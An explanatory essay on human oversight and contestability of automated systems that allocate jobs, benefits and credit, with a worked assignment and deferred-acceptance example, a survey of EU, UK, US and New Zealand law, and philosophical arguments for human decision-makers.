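# Human oversight and the right to challenge AI systems that allocate jobs, benefits and life chances

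## How allocation systems work and where a person can object

An allocation system is a computer-run rule or model that decides or recommends who receives a job, place, benefit or service, and how much of it. Government agencies use these systems to set hours of home care and levels of income support. Employers use them to filter job applications, lenders to approve or refuse credit, and school districts to place pupils. Many of these systems use no artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts fixed rules and programmed logic as automated decision-making alongside machine learning.

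*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, starts from the fact that offices made most of these decisions before software did. Officials usually made hiring, credit and admissions decisions under procedures that limited their discretion and required them to use relevant information, give reasons and hear challenges. These procedures existed because officials, like software, can be inscrutable and biased. When software takes over the work, those protections can disappear without anyone having decided to abolish them.

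People disagree about how much of that protection should remain, whether a person or a machine should make the final decision, and whether a single authority should ever do all the allocating. Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of system and what the affected person is objecting to.

### Three kinds of system

Some allocation systems determine whether a person is eligible for support or how much they receive. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on American public benefits, describes assessments in which software awards applicants points that determine which benefits they may receive. The tool that Australia uses to set care funding is another example.

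Others rank people or sort them into profiles. An employer's software ranks applicants by their CVs and passes the top of the list to an interviewer. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. According to the EDPS, officers used the rating to help decide whether to charge suspects or release them onto a rehabilitation programme. A score allocates nothing until someone sets a cutoff and decides what happens to the people on either side of it.

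Assignment systems match each person to one place out of many. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, a survey of the best-known method, lists labour-market clearinghouses and the school-choice systems of Boston and New York City among that method's uses. Schemes that place refugees in towns and new doctors in hospitals are also assignment systems.

How much a correction affects other people depends on the arrangement. If an agency has miscounted a claimant's points, it can raise her hours without changing anyone else's, budget permitting. On a ranked list with ten interview places, moving one applicant up to tenth pushes another down to eleventh. Under assignment, one change can set off a string of others, because the place a person moves into is usually taken.

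### Written rules and learned models

Every allocation system has an objective, which is the quantity its designers build it to maximise or the rule they build it to apply. Designers can implement the objective through written rules or a learned model. With written rules, people first set the criteria in a law, a policy or an employer's list of minimum qualifications, and programmers then turn them into code. With a learned model, people supply records of past cases and choose a target, and a statistical procedure calculates which features predict the target and how much weight each should carry.

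The target may be a past human decision, as when software learns to grade essays the way teachers graded earlier ones. Or it may be an outcome, such as a student's later grade average, in which case the college admits the applicants with the highest predictions. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* calls this second use predictive optimization and points out that it changes what officials argue about. When they write admissions rules by hand, they argue about criteria, such as how much weight to give hardship relative to exam results. Once they agree to predict grades, the data determines the weights, and they are left to argue mostly about the choice of target.

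Requiring an agency to name a target has the advantage of making it state what it is trying to achieve. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose work the chapter discusses, studied rules for housing assistance and found that housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens. Helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic aim, and the authorities rarely stated their reasons. The drawback of naming a target is that an agency with several aims must combine them into one, usually as a weighted sum, and such sums seldom get much public debate.

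Written rules go wrong in more ordinary ways. Programmers mistranslate a policy, or fill gaps in a vague one themselves, which amounts to making policy. Forms also have only the fields their designers thought of. In one automated assessment for state-provided carers, a person's amputation led the assessor to record that they had no foot problems.

People governed by a written formula cannot always read it. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026), an article by a specialist at the International Labour Office, compares several systems. Portugal's online calculators let citizens work out their entitlement in advance from the same legal formula that the administration applies. Colombia's Sisbén, a scoring system for social assistance, also used a formula, but its parameters for income capacity were confidential. Engineers can view the weights of a machine-learning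 model, so Frota's claim that nobody can observe such a model's parameters is too strong. But engineers mostly cannot tell from the weights why the model reached a decision, and a claimant needs those reasons to dispute it.

Frota concludes that a legal formula, a statistical score and a machine-learning model each fail differently, so people must contest them in different ways, through disclosure of the formula, published error rates, audits of the training data or legal review of the rules. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban put less weight on the distinction. They argue that the dangers to claimants overlap: faulty code, bad inputs, and no official free to notice that a case is unusual. Claimants often do not know that a computer is involved, let alone what kind of program it runs. Both positions seem right at different stages, since the method hardly matters to someone who has just lost her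 care hours but matters a great deal to whoever has to find the error.

### Ana, Ben and Cara

An invented example shows how an objective affects people. Three workers are available for three jobs, and a model predicts how much each worker would produce in each job, measured in a common unit.

| | Nurse | Driver | Clerk | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 5 | Clerk |
| Ben | 8 | 3 | 7 | Nurse |
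| Cara | 6 | 5 | 6 | Driver |

A planner wants the largest total output. Three people can fill three jobs in six ways, and the totals range from 14 to 21. The best assignment makes Ana a nurse, Ben a clerk and Cara a driver, for a total of 9 + 7 + 5 = 21.

Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Trying every arrangement soon becomes impractical, since twenty people and twenty jobs can be matched in more than two quintillion ways. In 1955, Kuhn's *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* gave a practical alternative. The method gives every person and every job a number, zero or higher, so that a person's number plus a job's number is at least that person's score in that job. Any arrangement uses each person and each job once, so its total score cannot exceed the sum of all these numbers. The method alternately improves the arrangement and lowers the sum until the total score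 equals the sum.

The ceiling here is easily found by assigning 0 to each person and assigning each job the best score anyone has in it, which is 9 for nurse, 5 for driver and 7 for clerk. These add up to 21, and the planner's arrangement also reaches 21, so no other arrangement can beat it. Ana could check this by hand without trusting the planner's software, which will matter when she complains.

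The calculation does not include anyone's preferences. If all three had their first choice, Ana would be a clerk, Ben a nurse and Cara a driver, and the total would be 5 + 8 + 5 = 18. The people who depend on the work would lose three units, as nursing output would drop from 9 to 8 and clerical output from 7 to 5.

Deferred acceptance is the standard procedure that starts from people's wishes. Gale and Shapley devised it for colleges and applicants in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). Each applicant ranks the places she would accept, and each college or employer ranks the applicants. Everyone applies to their first choice. An employer with one job provisionally holds the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, where the employer compares them with the person it is holding and keeps only the one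 it ranks highest. When no rejected applicant has a choice left to try, the provisional holdings become final.

Suppose employers rank applicants by predicted output. Ana applies to be a clerk, Ben a nurse and Cara a driver. No employer has two applicants, so the procedure ends after one round. Everyone gets their first choice, and the total predicted output is 18.

Suppose instead that Cara's first choice is the clerk's job and her second is driving, while Ana's second choice is nursing and Ben's is clerking. In the first round Ana and Cara both apply to be clerk. The office keeps Cara, who scores 6 there to Ana's 5, so Ana applies to the hospital. The hospital has been holding Ben, who scores 8, but it lets him go because Ana scores 9. Ben then applies to the office, where his score of 7 displaces Cara. Cara applies for the free driving job, and the procedure stops after four rounds. All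 three have their second choice, and the total is 21. Employers have to defer acceptance because otherwise the office would have committed to Cara in the first round and could not have taken Ben in the third.

The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both rather have each other than what they got. Gale and Shapley also proved that no other stable arrangement is better for any applicant. Their argument is roughly that an employer rejects Ana only when it holds someone it ranks higher, say Ben, who has already lost every place he liked better. If Ana got the job anyway, Ben would have to take a place he liked less, and he and the employer would prefer each other to what they had. Deferred acceptance therefore denies applicants only places they could not have had in any stable arrangement.

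The procedure is optimal for whichever side makes the applications. If the employers ask first, with everyone's original wishes unchanged, the hospital makes its offer to Ana, the driving firm to Cara and the office to Ben. Each worker gets one offer and keeps it if the job is acceptable at all, so the result is again the planner's 21. This arrangement is also stable, because although Ana would rather be a clerk, the office would rather have Ben. With the same scores, wishes and procedure, whether Ana works in a hospital or an office depends on which side asks first. No theorem establishes which side should be favoured, and Gale and Shapley favoured the applicants on the principle, which they admitted was vague, that "students should receive consideration over colleges".

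### What Ana can complain about

Suppose the planner's arrangement stands. Ana is a nurse and wants to be a clerk. She might make three different claims.

Ana might claim that a fact is wrong, but she can be right about an error in her file and still keep the same assignment. If her true prediction as a clerk was 9 and somebody typed 5, then making her a clerk, Ben a nurse and Cara a driver yields 22, and the planner's own objective requires the change. If the true figure was 7, the same arrangement yields only 20, and Ana stays where she is.

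Real files contain many errors that change results. Serbia's Social Card, a welfare registry launched in 2022, excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, disproportionately Roma and people with disabilities. Frota, drawing on an Amnesty International investigation, reports that the exclusions were often based on outdated or misclassified data, such as cars long since sold for scrap and a funeral donation counted as income. The design also limited social workers' discretion to visit households and check for themselves.

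Predictions make it harder to say what counts as a wrong fact. A learned model scores Ana by what happened with people whose records resemble hers. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an insurer that charges more for a bright red sports car because such cars have more accidents. A highly skilled driver may object that she is nothing like the other drivers, but every fact in her file is correct. Ana can correct the inputs to her prediction, but she can hardly show that the prediction itself is false, because it is about a job she has never done.

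Her second possible claim is that someone misapplied the rule. Imagine that a programmer, instead of maximising the total, wrote code that goes down a list and gives each person the best remaining job. Cara comes first, with 6 as a nurse and 6 as a clerk, and the code makes her a nurse. Ana gets clerk, Ben gets driver, and the total is 14, the worst of the six possibilities. Ben would have an excellent case. The planner promised the largest total, the data are right, and the code did something else. (Ana, as it happens, would be delighted.)

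She can make neither claim in this case, because we are assuming that her records are accurate and the model is as good as its makers say, and anyone can verify that 21 is the maximum. She can object that the planner is maximising the wrong thing, because her own wishes ought to count and the objective gives them no weight. Ben, who wanted to nurse, is in the same position, while Cara got what she asked for.

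If someone objects to the objective, the planner can change it and keep the method, for example by adding a bonus, w, for each person who gets their first choice. The planner's arrangement satisfies one first choice and scores 21 + w, while the arrangement Ana wants satisfies three and scores 18 + 3w. Hers scores higher when w exceeds 1.5. The remaining disagreement is about how many units of nursing and clerical work a satisfied worker is worth, which cannot be determined from the table of predictions.

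A person can object that an algorithm's objective fails to serve the institution's aim, or object to the aim itself. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American healthcare algorithm that chose patients for a programme of extra care. Its developers had it predict healthcare costs, and because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. The problem is usually described as one of measurement, in which cost was a poor proxy for need and a better target would fix it. The textbook chapter suggests that the health system may have wanted to cut costs. In that case the algorithm was doing what its owners wanted, and a complaint about measurement would not address their aim.

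For people in Ana's position, computer scientists most often propose a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the result. Hers might be, "If your predicted output as a clerk had been 9 rather than 5, you would be a clerk." This is true and could expose a typing error, but it cannot help her dispute the objective, because it holds the objective fixed.

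Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between the purposes an explanation can serve. A person may want to overturn a past decision, or to learn what to change so that a future decision is in her favour, which they call recourse. Both concern her own case. Whether anyone should be using the model is a question of justification, which they say concerns everyone subject to it. The burden of proof then shifts from the person affected, who has to find the error in her own decision, to the developers and the deciding authority, who have to show that the model is reliable. Ana's complaint arises from a single decision, but she is asking for the model's use to be justified, so a procedure designed to find errors in single decisions will tend to find none and close her file.

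One reply comes from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), which notes that when people give reasons for a decision, others may question whether those reasons are valid or point to further reasons that override them. Ana does the second. This kind of objection isn't specific to whole models, and people raise it with officials every day. But the paper concedes that what counts as a good reason depends so much on context that it is hard to state as a general rule. Designers therefore can't list every overriding reason in advance and build the list into the software.

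### Where people can step in

People can intervene at five points, and each suits some complaints better than others.

| Point | What people do there | Complaints it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose the objective, the method and whether to automate at all | The objective is wrong |
| Data entry | Supply, check and correct records | A fact is wrong |
| Decision | Act on the system's result, or let it take effect | An obvious error of fact or application |
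| Review | Re-examine a single case | A fact is wrong; someone misapplied the rule |
| Appeal | Ask an outside body to decide again | The same, and the objective if the body has power over it |

The EDPS focuses on the moment just before a result takes effect, when an operator can still prevent harm. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban think that is too narrow for public benefits. They want the people affected, especially current recipients, to have a say from the first discussion of whether to use a system until it is retired. A competent person at the moment of decision would be enough for an amputee whose form is misleading. That would be too late for Ana, because the planner settled her case when choosing what to maximise, quite possibly before anyone knew she would be one of the workers.

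The terms for what people are owed are listed here in roughly the order a person would need them. Notice means telling her that an allocation system is involved in a decision about her. Without notice, she cannot use the other protections. The Dutch fraud-scoring system SyRI, which combined up to 17 government databases, scored residents of low-income neighbourhoods without informing them. Consent is her agreement, given beforehand and with a real possibility of refusing. Deferred acceptance involves a little consent, because applicants leave off their lists any place they would never take, but the planner's calculation involves none.

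An explanation describes how Ana's result came about, while a justification gives reasons that make the result acceptable. She could have a complete explanation and still lack a justification. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts this distinction and adds the practical condition that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the deciding body never recorded.

Human review means a person looks at the system's result in a single case, before or after it takes effect. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban mention reviewers who keep or change the result, officials who use it as one tool in their own decision, and people who only supply information to a system that produces the decision. Only some of these reviewers have an override, the power to replace the system's result. In 2020 the English exams regulator standardised school grades by algorithm, and about 40 per cent of students received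 lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

An appeal is a challenge decided by someone other than the body that made the decision, with the power to change it. Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can dispute a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as providing enough information for a person to demand that a decision be revoked. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) defines it more broadly, requiring access to evidence, a forum, clear standards and effective remedies, and counts a forum without remedies as a failure even if it formally exists. The broader definition is more useful because being able to prove her case does little to help a claimant who has nowhere to take it.

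Even generous versions of these rights give Ana no straightforward remedy. An appeal body that checks facts and the application of rules must dismiss her case, because the planner made no mistake in either. A reviewer with the power to override the planner could make her a clerk anyway, but he would then be applying his own objective to one worker while the planner's objective applied to the rest. He would also have to move Ben, who holds the job she wants. Ben happens to want to work at the hospital, but if he had preferred to stay in the office, the reviewer could have satisfied Ana only by taking away a job that the rules had correctly given to him.

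## What the law grants people today

Ana's complaint fails because nobody made a mistake in her case. Even a person who can point to a mistake needs a law that entitles her to have it heard. Under European law, that right depends mostly on how much of the decision a computer made, while under American constitutional law it depends on what the person stands to lose. California has added a rule about computers for workers who face dismissal or discipline.

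### Article 22 and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online credit refusals and online recruitment without human intervention as examples. The article applies regardless of the technology used, so it covers a written points formula as well as a machine-learning model.

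Under the GDPR, an organisation may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, she can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not list them. Benefit agencies will mostly need such a law, because they have no contract with claimants, and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse consent. A claimant's right to a human reviewer therefore depends largely on her country's legislation.

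### The nominal human

The main problem with Article 22 of the GDPR is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an agency's software rejects 400 applications a day and the letters go out automatically, the article covers every applicant. The agency could then hire an official to confirm the rejections, giving him about a minute for each. If his confirmation counts as human involvement, the agency escapes the article for all 400 applicants, although the same people receive the same letters.

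European data protection authorities warned in joint guidelines of 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This test is sensible, but an applicant would struggle to apply it because only the agency knows whether its official opens the files. The GDPR's right to information about an automated decision is firmly guaranteed only where the decision is solely automated, so an applicant may have to prove that nobody really reviewed her case before she can get the information that would help her prove it.

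Drivers for Uber, the ride-hailing company, overcame this obstacle in court. Uber had dismissed them after its software flagged signs of fraud, and it told the courts that its staff had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its reviewers did anything of substance or what qualified them to do it. The appeal court considered the human review little more than symbolic, treated the dismissals as solely automated and held that the drivers were entitled to an explanation. In companion rulings on Uber and a rival platform, Ola, it also gave drivers rights to information about other automated decisions, including how the platforms allocated work.

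The ruling helps most where a company has kept poor records of its reviews. A firm that logs each reviewer's training, reading time and reasons has a much better defence. It may deserve one, though reviewers can also fill a log by clicking through cases without properly considering them.

The problem differs when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. In one case, a lender refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details secret, arguing that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

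The Court reasoned that the applicant could otherwise be left without an explanation. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency could explain the score but would have no duty to, because it would not count as having made a decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it binds organisations even if nobody invokes it.

"Draws strongly" is still vague. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal, but a lender that overrules low scores in a third of cases would be harder to classify. Although the case concerned credit, the ruling's logic seems to extend to employers who buy applicant rankings from software firms.

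### What an explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its significance and likely consequences. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

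The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because she could not understand either. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same limits.

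Companies often cite trade secrets to refuse explanations. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. An Austrian provision that generally ruled out access to trade secrets was incompatible with this requirement. The arrangement is fair in principle, but it requires the customer to go to a regulator or sue, even over a ten-euro phone contract.

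### The AI Act's postponed duties

Annex III of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruiting and dismissing workers, admitting students, scoring credit and assessing eligibility for public benefits. If such a system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful, Article 86 lets them demand that the organisation that used it explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right would still apply if a caseworker studied a score carefully for ten minutes before refusing a claim, although that review would take the case outside GDPR Article 22, which is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

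The Act also sets rules for human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stop them, and disregard or reverse their results. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result without enough checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them.

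These duties have two gaps. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so a claimant scored by a faulty points formula may have no rights under the Act. And Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but no means of reversing the decision. A person can complain to a regulator that someone has broken the Act, but the regulator has no general power to award her the benefit.

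Most of this does not yet apply. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments adopted on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* reported the new dates when negotiators agreed them in May. The duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. People probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027 either. Although it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems were also postponed.

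### Attempts to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. Its draft replaced the right not to be subject to significant automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations "may" make them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

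The proposed change to the contract exception could matter more in practice. To use the exception today, a lender has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if a clerk could assess the application just as well. The Commission's draft would apply the exception whether or not a human could have made the decision. A lender could then automate the decision on every application, though it would still have to provide human intervention if a refused applicant asked for it.

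Member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, were less keen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. In May, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a later compromise text that redrafted the article but began with the familiar statement that people have a right not to be subject to such decisions. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) both describe the position's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies without mentioning Article 22.

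Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects it to have one in February. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text.

The United Kingdom has already replaced its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, lets organisations automate most significant decisions even when none of the three exceptions applies. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, which will affect many disability and care claims. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply even where a statute authorises the automation, so on this point a British benefit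 claimant has a clearer entitlement than the GDPR alone gives a French one.

Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This definition should cover cases where an official has only a minute for each file. However, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a government that uses many of these systems can also adjust the test that applies to them.

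### Hearings and dismissals in the United States

The strongest right to a hearing is much older than these laws and has nothing to do with computers. In the 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after a caseworker's recommendation and a written review by a senior official. The family could get a full hearing only afterwards, when it might already have nothing to live on. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required the hearing to come first.

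The Court held that recipients must receive timely notice with reasons, and be able to speak in person at the hearing, present evidence and question the witnesses against them. They may bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. The person deciding must be impartial and must not have taken part in the original decision. That person must base the conclusion on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and say what it relied on.

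The right to a hearing under *Goldberg* depends on the loss of a benefit, regardless of how the agency made the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the hearing by adding a clerk to an automated process. The Constitution restrains governments, so the ruling does not protect someone fired by a private employer or refused a loan by a private lender. The Court also narrowed its approach in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a full hearing. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. An error-prone algorithm should strengthen a claimant's case on the risk of error, if she can find out how often it errs.

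Private employees in the United States have generally had much less, since most employers can dismiss workers without giving a reason. On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer sees in her file that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the software's result against her.

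The employer must then tell her in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that the state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law. These rights do not amount to an appeal, because the contact works for the employer that dismissed her.

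It is uncertain how much the corroboration will achieve. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* says that reviewers must bring their own evidence. But according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, they may use the information underlying the result or other material, such as personnel records and witness interviews. A reviewer who rereads the timecards the software used will probably agree with its result, even if the timecards are wrong. The word "primarily" also creates a new threshold, because an employer that says the score was one consideration among several owes the employee neither corroboration nor a notice.

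SB 947 is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. HR Dive reported that he complained of that bill's "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Rejected job applicants therefore get no help from SB 947 and must rely on other law, such as the discrimination statutes at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. Most accounts, including TechRadar's, say SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027, though one of the two National Law Review articles gives 1 January.

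### New Zealand's benefit appeals

A New Zealand bill of 2026 would allow automated systems to make benefit decisions. The country's Privacy Act has no counterpart to Article 22, so claimants have no general right to avoid such decisions, and agencies have no reason to add a human reviewer in name only. Claimants can already challenge a benefit decision before a benefits review committee, which includes a community representative and two officials who took no part in the decision, and then appeal to the independent Social Security Appeal Authority. Unless Parliament changes this process, it should work as well for automated decisions as for those made by officials.

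| Law | What triggers the right | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Appeal | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Yes | Logic and consequences | On request under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise depends on the authorising law | No general appeal on the merits; regulator or court can enforce the GDPR | May 2018 |
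| EU: AI Act | Significant decision using a high-risk system's output | Yes | System's role and main elements of the decision | Trained overseer; no individual right to a fresh decision | None; complaint to regulator | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for products |
| UK: 2025 Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Information about the decision; logic on request | On request | No general appeal on the merits; regulator or court can enforce the Act | February 2026 |
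| US: *Goldberg* | Government stops welfare payments | Before payments stop | Reasons | Hearing before payments stop | Impartial official, then usually the courts | 1970 |
| California: SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal relying primarily on a system | After the decision | Description of the employee's data, on request | Corroboration before the decision | None | July 2027 |
| New Zealand: existing benefit law | Benefit decision | Of the decision | Reasons on request | Review committee | Independent authority | November 2018 |

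The right to "contest" a decision under the GDPR and the British Act is weaker than it sounds, because the organisation that made the decision also hears the challenge. A regulator or court can find that the organisation broke data protection law, but will not ordinarily decide that the applicant should have had the loan. The American and New Zealand benefit procedures do let someone who was not involved in the original decision reconsider whether the person qualifies. That reviewer must still apply the existing benefit rules, so an objection like Ana's would usually fail there too.

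## The view that a person must make the decision

The laws described above provide a human decision-maker only under certain conditions. Some philosophers and lawyers think people should have one even where software makes fewer mistakes. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, opposes such a right and points out that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. It could mean that a person decides every case, any case the software would refuse, or only those cases where someone asks for a human decision.

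These options require very different numbers of staff. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a day, its software would refuse 400 of them, and an official working a seven-and-a-half-hour day needs twenty minutes to read a file properly. Deciding every claim by hand would take about 45 officials, and deciding only the refusals would take 18. If officials decided only the refusals where the claimant asked for a person, and a tenth did, two would be enough. Anyone who argues for human decisions therefore needs to say which of these options their argument supports.

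### A circumstance nobody foresaw

In a hypothetical training scheme, software rejects anyone who has dropped out of a course in the past two years. One applicant, Dina, left her last course because the college went bankrupt. Her record is accurate, and the software applies the rule correctly. The people who wrote the rule wanted to save places for students likely to complete the course. They never thought about bankrupt colleges, and if they had, they would probably have let her in. A learned model might do no better. If its training data contains few bankruptcies, it will score Dina by what happened to other people who left early.

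Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from patterns in whole populations, whereas the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

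The scheme's managers could help later applicants by adding a question about closed colleges to the form, but someone has to notice the problem first, and the next unforeseen case will involve something else. A better objection is that officials generalise too. An official who excuses Dina relies on the general principle that students are not to blame for a bankruptcy. If individual justice excludes all generalisation, hardly any official provides it. A more modest version of the view avoids this objection by requiring that someone be able to see when a fact missing from the form matters, given the purpose of the rule, and be free to act on it.

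It is less clear than it used to be that only a human can do this. A language model can read a letter from Dina and identify the bankruptcy as relevant. The scheme might not let the model make the decision, but the reason would then be the model's reliability, which could improve.

Dina knows why she left, so a human decision on request could be enough for her, provided she can explain herself in her own words. But Binns warns that uneven use of human judgment can itself create inequities. If a classmate from the same college assumes that nothing can be done and never writes, only Dina gets a place. An official's review of every refusal would reduce this unfairness, but only if the official contacts applicants, because the bankruptcy isn't in the classmate's file either. Reviewing approvals would help people in their position much less.

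### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that humans catch machines' errors to weaken as technology improves, so they look for a reason for human judgment that would still hold. They propose that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to the effects of such decisions. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror could one day be a defendant, and so can look at the accused and think "there but for the grace of god". Software cannot go to prison, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

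The argument applies fairly well to public benefits, since a caseworker could become disabled and need the home care she now allocates. It is weaker where the roles are unlikely to reverse, as when an official with a permanent post and a good pension decides claims for income support. It is also uncertain whether the argument applies to private employers, because it depends on equality between citizens in a democracy, and a company's executives do not ordinarily claim to govern on behalf of the applicants they reject.

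Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. Reversible roles may then be necessary only while humans are the judges. This is plausible if the aim is to restrain judges who would otherwise be careless with people unlike themselves, since software has no comfortable position to protect. But the officials who choose the software's objective do have such a position, and few of them will ever depend on its results.

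Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. If an agency programmed leniency, for example by ignoring each claimant's first missed appointment, claimants would be entitled to it under the rules, and mercy usually means sparing someone who has no such entitlement. The claim that mercy cannot be automated seems right on that understanding, but it does not show how much mercy an agency should exercise. Officials may be kinder to claimants they find sympathetic. If a training course is full, an official who admits one applicant out of mercy takes a place from someone who qualified.

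For benefits, a human decision on each refusal would preserve most of what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value. Taken alone, their ideal of role reversal seems to require a human judge in every case, since a jury decides acquittals as well as convictions. But they defend human judgment only in certain areas, and mercy matters only to people who would otherwise lose.

### Decisions people can follow

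A public body can make accurate decisions and still lack the right to impose them. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that the legitimacy of a public decision depends on both its results and how the procedure treats people, who must be able to take part in the procedure and understand it. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits people's participation and understanding.

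Danaher compares this to an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. He thinks citizens need to understand more than that. If a tax agency uses an algorithm to choose whom to audit, in his view people need to know more than its purpose of picking likely evaders. They need not understand every technical detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, because otherwise the state would be coercing them without respecting their moral equality.

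Requiring understandable software would be the simplest solution. Danaher does not rule it out, but he expects resistance from companies with trade secrets and from agencies worried that people will game the system. Machine-learning models are often hard to interpret. Programmers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so someone who understands one component may not understand the result.

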